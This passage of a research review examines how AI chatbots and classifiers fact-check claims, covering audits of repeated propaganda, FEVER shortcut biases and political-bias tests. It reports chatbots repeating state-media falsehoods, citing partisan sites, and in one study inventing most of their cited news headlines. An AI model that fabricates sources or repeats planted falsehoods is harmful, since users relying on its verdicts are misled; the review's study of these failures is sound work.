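Abu-Fadel reports that 12 of the 180 chatbot answers (7%) did none of these. The rest, about 18%, were muddled. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The source was a video that imitated the magazine's branding, and Meta AI's answer expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

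The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). A page failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood. That standard was lenient, but one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries mostly debunked the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's mostly didn't.

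Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many answers scored as failures contained useful context and links. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been fewer good sources on those subjects.

How often chatbots repeat falsehoods can also depend on the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. In response to innocent and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin.

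| Subject of the false claims | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Mistral's chatbot, for instance, answered in English that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it affirmed the claim and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

This comparison is more informative than either total because only the language changed. The scores of individual chatbots are much less certain because each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language. Meta AI's increase from 10% to 25%, for example, is a change from two false answers to five.

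Lin and Blachez suggest that the chatbots did worse on Taiwan because few international outlets report its local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. This explanation fits the English results better than the Mandarin ones, since Taiwan has a large Mandarin-language press. With only five claims about each subject, the Taiwan claims may also just have been harder.

Training data could contribute too. Lin and Blachez cite a 2026 study in *Nature* that examined material about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset. Almost a quarter of it overlapped substantially with phrases from state-coordinated media. According to NPR, the researchers also found that models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. These findings link state media to the tone of the answers. However, a favourable tone does not make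 a verdict wrong, and state media publish largely for human readers.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Domestic campaigners can also fill gaps in coverage. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit of "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets, in Politico magazine. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues in the US midterm elections. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%.

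The analysts based their questions on topics that 12 of these sites had recently covered, which made searches more likely to find the sites. Questions on independently chosen topics would probably produce a lower figure. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts note that the left-leaning sites publish much more often.

The audit measured how often chatbots cited pink slime sites, not how often their answers were false. A partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly, and the chatbots usually cited other sources as well. In 7.7% of answers, the text cited only pink slime sites. The result shows that searches easily retrieve these sites, but not how often the sites change an answer.

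### Breaking news and misidentified images

Many chatbot errors about current events don't require planted pages. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026 in which its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions just before publishing a fact-check. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

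Of the 33 entries on its list from before publication, 27 concern images or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. But at least one case involved fake articles: a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news stories as evidence.

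Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing its articles. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, but two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then answered that he was not the mayor. These results suggest that a new fact-check can fill a data void within days. But the trial had no comparison group of claims without a fact-check, and other outlets may have published corrections in the same period.

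Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar objection and added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. This could matter a lot, because a model without the image has to rely on the text around it.

DFRLab found similar problems in a 2025 study of about 130,000 posts on X about the war between Israel and Iran. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, it sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, occasionally within the same minute. A planted page would not explain such quick reversals, which look more like ordinary error.

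### Why the rates don't form a trend

The totals in NewsGuard's regular audits depend heavily on how NewsGuard treats refusals, so changes in them may not reflect progress or decline. The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), The Decoder, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two.

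| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers that chatbots gave in NewsGuard's audits nearly doubled. The chatbots also debunked more claims, because they had stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average "fail rate" had doubled. Under the definition in its July report, which counts both refusals and false answers as failures, the rate had fallen from 49% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so they did become less reliable, but by less than the press release implied.

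*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Refusals also explain most of this difference, because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

The choice of claims also affects the results. The share of false answers rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, but the chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. A typical round uses only ten claims, so two or three difficult ones can shift the total considerably.

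The 2026 results don't show a clear improvement either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for false claims in the news. The July rate for English was 24%, but it covered only pro-China claims and left out the malign prompts. The wording of a prompt can make a large difference even when nobody intends to mislead the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots on fresh news, found "acute fragility" when the prompts were flawed.

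The models tested also differ from one audit to the next, and product names can hide this. NewsGuard's description of its July 2026 test lists ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both from 2024. An average across such a mixture is a poor measure of how the newest chatbots handle planted content.

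## Shortcuts learned from labelled fact-checks

A classifier trained on labelled claims can return wrong verdicts even without an attacker, because training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns unrelated to whether a claim is true.

### Verdicts without evidence

FEVER, the collection behind many of the experiments above, contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. They altered true statements to produce false ones, often by adding a negation. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the classifier BERT to label FEVER claims without any evidence. Always choosing the same label would have scored 33.3%. BERT scored 61.7% by relying on the claims' wording, a learned shortcut called claim-only bias. Its score was only about eight points below that of NSMN, a leading system that used the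 evidence.

Some of that score could reflect knowledge, since BERT's general training included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations that carry general knowledge and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% and 54.1% respectively, so the wording of the claims seems to explain most of the result.

In FEVER's training data, refuted claims contained 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 88% of those of "failed to" and 90% of those of "yet to". These phrases also predicted the labels in FEVER's development set, so relying on them raises a classifier's score on an ordinary test. But real claims don't follow this pattern. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until she won in July 2019. A classifier that associates "failed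 to" with falsehood would have rejected the claim even while it was true, and would have been right after her win only by luck.

### Measuring how much a phrase gives away

A rare phrase can look more revealing than it is. If it occurs once, in a refuted claim, then 100% of its occurrences are in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

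LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here, w is a phrase and l is a label. The term p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the collection that are occurrences of w in claims labelled l. Similarly, p(l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in claims labelled l, and p(l | w) is the share of occurrences of w that are in those claims.

In this invented example, a collection has 1,000,000 phrase occurrences, 300,000 of them in refuted claims. The logarithm is natural.

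| Phrase | Occurrences | In refuted claims | LMI with "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.00157 |
| A rare phrase | 10 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| "is a" | 20,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

For "did not", p(w, l) is 1,600 / 1,000,000 = 0.0016, p(l | w) is 0.8 and p(l) is 0.3. The LMI is 0.0016 × log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.00157. The rare phrase predicts the label perfectly but appears in few claims, so its LMI is about 130 times smaller. "Is a" is common but does not help predict the label, because 30% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, the same as for phrases in general. In the real FEVER data, "did not" ranked first for refuted claims, with an LMI of 0.00148.

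### A test that wording can't solve

Schuster and colleagues built a balanced test set to find out whether classifiers used the evidence. They took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated the opposite facts. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, as in this example about the basketball player Magic Johnson.

| Claim | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played only for the Giants |
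|---|---|---|
| He did not play for the Lakers | Refuted | Supported |
| He played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a classifier that uses only the claim will be right exactly half the time. The invented evidence also contradicts real-world facts, so general knowledge doesn't help either.

NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.7% on this test, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Schuster and colleagues built the test from pairs that NSMN had judged correctly, so it wasn't a random sample. But the labels were sound, since two people who checked 285 of the pairs agreed with 94% of the labels. Both classifiers had received the evidence during training, yet they did little better than guessing on a test that required them to use it.

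Newer models can also learn to classify FEVER claims without evidence. When Leite and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on claims alone, the models scored 82.8% and 84.4% on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. These models contain much more factual knowledge than BERT did, so their scores probably reflect both shortcuts and knowledge.

### When one label is more common

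A classifier can also learn which answer is usually right. In the part of FEVER that Leite and colleagues used for training, 72.9% of claims are true. A classifier that has learned this proportion starts with odds of 72.9 to 27.1, or about 2.7 to 1, that a new claim is true. Evidence then changes the odds:

new odds of "true" = starting odds × (probability of the evidence if true / probability of the evidence if false)

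Suppose the classifier receives evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is false. This halves the odds that the claim is true to about 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57%, so the verdict is still "supported". If the classifier had started from even odds, the same evidence would have lowered the probability to 33% and the verdict would have been "refuted".

Leite and colleagues corrected for this by weighting false claims more heavily in training, in proportion to their rarity. Here, a false claim would count about 2.7 times as much as a true one. The model then starts again from even odds that a claim is true, but that isn't always right either. The best starting point is the share of true claims among those users will submit, which operators may not know.

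Archives of real fact-checks, such as AVeriTeC, usually contain more false claims than true ones. A classifier trained on them without correction would reject too many true claims. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022) describes a problem with balancing the labels by adding true stories from trusted news outlets. The added stories may differ from the fact-checked claims in age or style, so a classifier could learn to detect how old a text is instead of whether it is true.

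### What fact-checkers choose to check

These archives aren't a random sample of claims for other reasons too. Organisations choose which speakers, subjects and languages to cover, and researchers choose which organisations to include. In the English-language collection by Altuncu and colleagues, one organisation contributed 20,977 of the 118,112 fact-checks and another contributed 96. Reuters is missing because of blocks on automated copying, *The Washington Post* because of a paywall, and Deutsche Welle because of server problems.

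*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. Compared with true statements, false ones had 1.88 times the odds of mainly mentioning Democrats and 0.74 times the odds of mainly mentioning Republicans. The Republican gap was smaller when elections were further away. Politicians from both parties appeared more often as elections approached.

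An odds ratio is the same whichever variable is treated as the outcome, so these figures also imply that if half of the other statements in the archive were false, about 65% of those mainly mentioning Democrats would be false. A classifier might then learn to use a Democrat's name as a clue to the label, much like "did not" in FEVER.

This doesn't mean that fact-checkers judged Democrats more harshly, because the study counted who was mentioned, not who was speaking, and many false statements about Democrats are attacks on them. After accounting for hostile language, Chuai and colleagues found that the false statements leaned pro-Republican. They had no record of the claims the organisations decided not to check, so they couldn't separate the effect of editorial choices from differences in which claims were circulating. A classifier could still learn the association, whatever its cause.

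Chuai and colleagues didn't train a classifier to test whether this happens. The closest evidence comes from Thorne and Vlachos's *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020). They trained RoBERTa on Liar-Plus and MultiFC, two collections of real fact-checked claims. On a true-or-false version of Liar-Plus, the model scored 72.6% from the claim alone and 70.5% when it also received the accompanying text. On MultiFC, the scores were 46.0% and 44.8%. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the pattern to political viewpoints in the data. The accompanying text often isn't proper evidence, which may be why it didn't help. Some of the claim-only accuracy may also reflect an uneven distribution of labels.

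People's judgments can add further patterns. *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) lists 39 biases that could affect human fact-checkers and so enter training labels, though the list doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Software can also introduce errors. Altuncu and colleagues could convert only 72,309 of their fact-checks to standard labels by simple rules, and used a model with 84.9% accuracy to label most of the rest.

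### Languages with few fact-checks

Most languages have far less training data than English. *X-FACT* (2021) collected 31,189 claims in 25 languages, an average of about 1,250 per language. A claim-only classifier again did much better than always choosing the most common label. When the researchers replaced each claim's search results with random ones in the same language, a model trained to use evidence did about as well as the claim-only classifier. The benefit of learning to use evidence didn't carry over to a test set of languages absent from training, where the claim-only classifier did slightly better than the model with real search results.

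Models not trained on these labels also struggle with X-FACT. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 from memory on nine collections. It averaged 84.0 out of 100 but scored only 62.8 on X-FACT, its lowest result. Another method's X-FACT score rose from 51.0 to 73.0 when it could search, close to its average of 76.5 with search. Missing knowledge therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. The collections also differ in difficulty and in their mix of labels, so language may not explain the whole gap.

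### Remedies and their costs

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts by giving more weight to training claims that broke a pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". They chose the weights to spread each phrase as evenly as possible across the labels, with a penalty for large weights. This reduced refuted claims' share of the weighted occurrences of "did not" from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third expected from an even split across three labels.

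Thorne and Vlachos instead used about 700 balanced pairs like the Magic Johnson ones for further training. This taught the classifiers to use the evidence but also made them forget some of what they had learned from FEVER. To limit the forgetting, Thorne and Vlachos used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = sum over all parameters of (λ / 2) × F × (new value − old value)²

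F estimates how much the original task depends on a parameter, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Training can therefore change unimportant parameters freely but must keep important ones close to their original values. The table shows accuracy before and after each remedy.

| Remedy | Classifier | Ordinary FEVER test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | BERT | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
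| Further training on balanced pairs | BERT | 86.9% → 78.8% | 74.8% → 87.1% |
| The same, with EWC | BERT | 86.9% → 82.2% | 74.8% → 85.1% |
| Balanced pairs mixed into the original training | BERT | 86.9% → 86.9% | 74.8% → 79.2% |
| Balanced pairs mixed into the original training | RoBERTa | 88.1% → 88.1% | 78.3% → 87.0% |

The reweighting results come from a different version of the balanced test, so only the changes can be compared with the other rows, and only roughly. Reweighting needs no new data but helped little, perhaps because combinations of words can still predict a label when no single phrase does. Balanced pairs helped much more, but people have to write them by hand. Part of the loss on FEVER arose because the balanced pairs had no "not enough evidence" examples, which made BERT worse at predicting that label. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from the shortcuts themselves,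 in which case losing it doesn't really matter. For RoBERTa, simply mixing in the pairs achieved most of the gain without any loss.

Another approach is to use claims that annotators didn't invent. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) took yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators turned these into about 11,000 claims, changing as few words as possible. On the supported and refuted claims in this dataset, later named AmbiFC, a BERT model given only the claim scored 71.7%, just three points more than always choosing the more common label.

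The drawback was much less certain labels, because real questions are often vague. A claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK and false in the US. For 15% of the claims, some sections of the Wikipedia page supported the claim while others refuted it. Agreement between annotators was only κ = 0.361, even though Thorne and colleagues collected five judgments on every section where someone had found evidence. The claims are also mostly about subjects such as laws and films, not viral rumours. Still, they exposed a weakness that did not show up in tests on FEVER. A model trained on FEVER to pick out evidence had an F1 of 75.4% on FEVER but only 19.8% on the new claims.

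Building a dataset carefully can also reduce the bias in invented claims. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a classifier given only the claims, without the evidence, scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

### Do prompted models have the same problem?

Most current AI fact-checkers are general language models that follow a prompt. They were not trained specifically to predict FEVER's labels, so they are less likely to treat "did not" as a sign of falsehood. However, their general training can introduce other biases and may have included these public datasets.

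Language models can reach a verdict without evidence by relying on memory. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) prompted five open models to label FEVEROUS claims as supported or refuted. The models scored 61–64% from the claim alone and 76–82% with the correct evidence. The models that Leite and colleagues had trained on FEVEROUS claims scored 62–65% without evidence. The two tests used different samples, but the similarity between the scores without evidence suggests that training on FEVEROUS taught few shortcuts that let a model score higher than it could from memory.

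Without evidence, the largest of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, leaned heavily towards "refuted", recognising 91% of the refuted claims but only 34% of the supported ones. A model can therefore lean towards "false" without being trained on a skewed archive. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) found a similar lean in a system that did use evidence, and suggests that one contradiction is enough to refute a claim, while support has to cover every part of it.

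Models can also answer from memory instead of the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge FEVER claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that depends on its evidence should usually switch to "not enough evidence", so its accuracy against the original labels should fall almost to zero.

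| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share of that accuracy left after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 80.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.2% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 83.1% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 1% |

Some of the unchanged verdicts were reasonable, because the remaining text could contain other evidence. But after four rounds of deletions, the prompted Llama model still had about a third of its original accuracy, and it sometimes cited an irrelevant sentence to justify the same verdict.

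Ordinary training on FEVER made Llama more accurate but much less sensitive to the evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Deng and colleagues left out all claims labelled "not enough evidence", so the trained model had no examples of when to use that label. As a remedy, they included each training claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and labelled the second copy "not enough evidence". This hardly changed accuracy on FEVER, but on a collection of climate claims the model scored 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. An operator may accept that loss when checking breaking news, where the model's memory is often out of date.

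A model's memory can also affect the search. In some systems, the model first writes imaginary documents about the claim and then looks for real ones that resemble them. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to write supporting, refuting or neutral versions of these documents. The model sometimes refused to write in support of claims it judged false. Although about half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each version, the final verdicts changed little.

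Even a model that uses its evidence can take a shortcut by matching words. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, a model built for checking claims against documents, answered that the document didn't support the claim. To see how often tests require more than matching, Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on nine datasets. In most cases, finding a passage that closely matched the claim was enough. This result probably overstates how easy the tests are, because it leaves out the 21% of cases in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the reference label, which may have included many of the hardest.

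## Political and source bias in language models that judge claims

Even a chatbot that was never trained on fact-check labels may have picked up a political lean from its other training. People debating this lean often mix up the opinions a model expresses, the sources it prefers and the errors in its verdicts.

Only a pattern of wrong verdicts that favours one side shows that a chatbot's fact-checking is biased. Its political opinions and source preferences are good reasons to look for such a pattern, but they don't establish it. Suppose a chatbot says it favours a higher minimum wage, and cites *The New York Times* more often than Fox News on the subject. A user then submits the claim that employment in one state fell after its minimum wage rose, and official figures confirm the fall. If the chatbot returns "supported", its verdict is correct despite its opinion and choice of sources.

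### Opinions

There is fairly strong evidence that chatbots tend to express left-leaning opinions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared the wording of 20 chat models with speeches in the US Congress, classified their policy recommendations, scored their tone towards 290 public figures and gave them three political questionnaires. On average, the models were left of centre on all four measures. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, leaned less. One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini did the classifying for two of the measures and may itself lean left, since the larger GPT-4o ranked among the most left-leaning models in the study.

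Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, used more realistic prompts, modelled on real users' requests, to ask eight models to write about 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters' opinions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones and found that the models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-conservative parties.

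None of these studies asked a model whether a factual claim was true.

### Preferred sources

There is less evidence on source bias. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, asked three models to prove or disprove 12 statements about US politics, such as the claim that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of American cars. The prompt listed ten news outlets to draw on, of which four lean left, three are centrist and three lean right. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly favoured *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* or Fox News. The pattern was less clear for Gemini 1.5 Flash, because 99.4% of its answers named none of the ten outlets.

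Proma and colleagues ran each statement 160 times, which gave 1,920 answers per model. Each model's preference was stable across repeats of these statements, but 12 statements are too few to establish how it behaves on politics in general. The models also seem to have invented most of their evidence. For 3,990 of GPT-4o-mini's 4,096 complete citations, a news search found no headline similar to the one the model gave. The study therefore mainly measured which newspapers the models named for made-up headlines. A chatbot with a search tool chooses among real pages and may choose differently.

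The prompts also told the models whether each statement was true, so the models had no verdict to get wrong.

An experiment by Bakke and Heggelund gives a better idea of whether one-sided evidence changes verdicts. For 500 AVeriTeC claims, Llama 3.1 wrote imaginary supporting, refuting or neutral documents to guide the search for real ones. Of all the documents found by the supporting or refuting version of the system, only 42% were found by both. The overlap between other pairs of versions was as high as 56%. Compared with the ordinary system, the supporting version raised the share of "supported" verdicts by four percentage points, and the refuting and neutral versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points.

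These are net changes, so individual verdicts that moved in opposite directions can cancel out. The four versions of the system gave three different verdicts on one false claim about a Republican congressman. Still, it is mildly reassuring that a slanted search did not make the verdicts equally slanted. The different documents may have contained much the same information.

In the same experiment, Llama refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when the prompt asked for a supporting document, but for only two when it asked for a refuting one. For example, it would not write in support of the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Such a refusal is sensible in a chatbot, but here it means the system searches harder for evidence against a claim than for it. The effect was probably small because the model was asked for eight documents per claim and, for the 94 affected claims, refused only about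 two of the eight on average. The refusals could create a political skew if one party's claims triggered more of them than the other's. Bakke and Heggelund didn't test for that, and they used only a small model with eight billion parameters.

### The paired-claim test

A paired-claim test measures bias in a model's verdicts. The tester submits the same claim twice, changing only one feature, such as the speaker's party, and checks whether the verdict changes.

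The table shows invented results for 1,000 claims, each attributed once to a politician from party A and once to a politician from party B.

| | Judged true under B's name | Judged false under B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Judged true under A's name | 500 | 30 |
| Judged false under A's name | 60 | 410 |

The verdict was worse for party A in 60 pairs and for party B in 30. The net skew is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or three percentage points against party A.

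McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain this. If the party made no difference, the 90 changed verdicts should split about evenly. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time, so this skew is very unlikely to be an accident. A test of only 100 pairs, with changes of six and three, would have the same net skew of three points but a statistic of only 1, which is inconclusive.

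The total number of changes also matters. Here 9% of the verdicts changed, three times the net skew. Many of those changes may be random, and the tester can check this by submitting some prompts twice.

### How post-training changed whom models doubt

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) used paired claims to find when in training a bias appears. Their main test varied the job, not the party, of the person who posted a claim, comparing service and manual workers with professionals such as accountants and executives.

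A base model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot, first through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and later through preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. Each developer uses different data and steps. This study was possible because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published its post-training recipe, Tülu 3, along with copies of the models from each stage.

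The claims came from PolitiFact. In one of them, a social media user says that Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar, which PolitiFact rated false. The user's profile might describe a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a vice-president at a logistics company. The model had to answer "true" or "false", and AlDahoul and Zaki recorded the probability it gave to each word:

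p = P(false) / (P(true) + P(false))

The job gap is p for the lower-status jobs minus p for the higher-status ones, in probit units. A gap of 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. A positive gap means the model rates claims as less credible when the poster has a lower-status job.

Training can also change how a model responds to irrelevant details, such as a poster's star sign or favourite colour. AlDahoul and Zaki measured these changes and counted an effect of the poster's job only if it was clearly larger. They also checked that each model treated posters with a record of false posts as less credible, and excluded Google's Gemma 3 because it failed this check in one of the two profile formats.

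The main comparison used 1,792 claims and six families of models. The table shows how post-training changed the job gap in three of them.

| Model | Recipe | Change in job gap | Percentage points when undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's | −0.002 | −0.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 | +0.021 | +0.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Based on Tülu 3 | +0.023 | +0.9 |

The first two models started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from the recipe. The recipes of Meta, Alibaba and Mistral produced no change larger than drift.

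Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. In a later test on 400 new claims, OLMo 2's base model had a job gap of −0.009, meaning it was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters. The gap was +0.010 after supervised fine-tuning and +0.014 in the final model. In Tülu 3, the change reached +0.012 after supervised fine-tuning, +0.016 after preference tuning and +0.021 at the end.

AlDahoul and Zaki also examined OLMo 2's internal numbers at each stage of training. They averaged the difference between the numbers for lower-status and higher-status versions of the same poster, and called the result the status direction. A simple program could read the poster's job from the internal numbers almost perfectly at every stage, so training changed how the job affected the model's answers, not how well the model registered it. Pushing the base model's internal numbers along the status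 direction moved its answers towards "true". After fine-tuning, the same kind of push moved them towards "false". The size of this shift roughly matched the job gap, and random pushes of the same length had much less effect. The first round of the experiment narrowly missed its target, so the researchers fixed their predictions before the second round, and all of them held.

The effect on verdicts was smaller than the paper's title suggests. Only about 2% of pairs received different verdicts at any stage. These differences gave lower-status posters a net advantage of 0.9 percentage points in the base model and 0.1 points in the final model, which is indistinguishable from zero. By the paired-claim test, then, post-training made OLMo 2's verdicts more even, and the suspicion appears only in the probabilities behind them.

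The training data that caused the reversal remains unknown. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations used for fine-tuning and found hardly any in which someone with a named job made a claim. No single source paired lower-status jobs with replies that expressed doubt.

On 10 October 2026, they ran a similar test on seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None judged claims from lower-status posters more harshly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them slightly more leniently, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. When given no poster profiles, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini labelled 68–70% of the true claims false. This general lean towards "false" was much stronger than any effect of the poster's job.

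An appendix reports a secondary test of party labels on 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training increased doubt about posts by a "Proud Republican", relative to posts by a "Proud Democrat", by 0.021 in Llama 3.1 and 0.064 in Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 increase equals about 2.6 percentage points when the model is undecided. In OLMo 2, the shift was 0.024 in the opposite direction. The Tülu 3 figure is larger than any job effect in the table, but it measures a change during training, not how skewed the final model was. The test also excludes partisan disputes, where party labels would probably matter most.

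### Kinder and harsher words

A claim's wording can suggest a political side even when no speaker is named. In German debates, for example, "economic refugee" is more common on the right and "person seeking protection" on the left. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether such words change models' verdicts. They took German claims from fact-checks, tweets and news articles and replaced one word in each with a kinder or harsher term for the same thing, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Two people discarded pairs in which the swap had changed the factual meaning, leaving 930 of 3,677.

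Six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, labelled both versions of each claim true or false from memory. Jakob and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how much several factors contributed to the probability of a "true" verdict. The factors included the reference label, the model's verdict on the original wording, whether either word was judgmental, and whether the change in wording moved the claim to the political left or right.

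Judgmental words, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power plants, made a "true" verdict less likely. This effect was statistically significant in 32 of 33 tests, which covered different models, prompts and subject areas. The wording's political leaning had a significant effect in only six tests, four favouring left-leaning wording and two favouring right-leaning wording.

A political effect could still be large where it occurred. For Llama 3.3 70B with the simple prompt, the coefficient for direction was −0.2282. If the model would otherwise call a claim true half the time, this implies that it would do so about 56% of the time with left-leaning wording and 44% with right-leaning wording. The average effect must be smaller, since most claims aren't so close to an even split.

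Asking the models to judge objectively didn't solve the problem. Llama 3.3's overall lean to the left was no longer significant, but a significant lean to the right appeared on economic claims. Llama 4 Maverick gave no usable answer for 92% of the claims, so Jakob and colleagues left out those results.

PolBiX supports an effect of judgmental words more strongly than it supports the absence of political bias. Five annotators labeled each word's political leaning, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.224. Labels this noisy make a real political effect harder to detect. Most of the annotators also scored as economically left-leaning on a test they took, and GPT-4o mini, one of the models evaluated, had suggested many of the word pairs.

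A model is also not always wrong to react to a harsh word. The phrase "dirt slingers," for example, adds an opinion to the claim, and a model that can answer only "true" or "false" cannot accept the fact while rejecting the insult.

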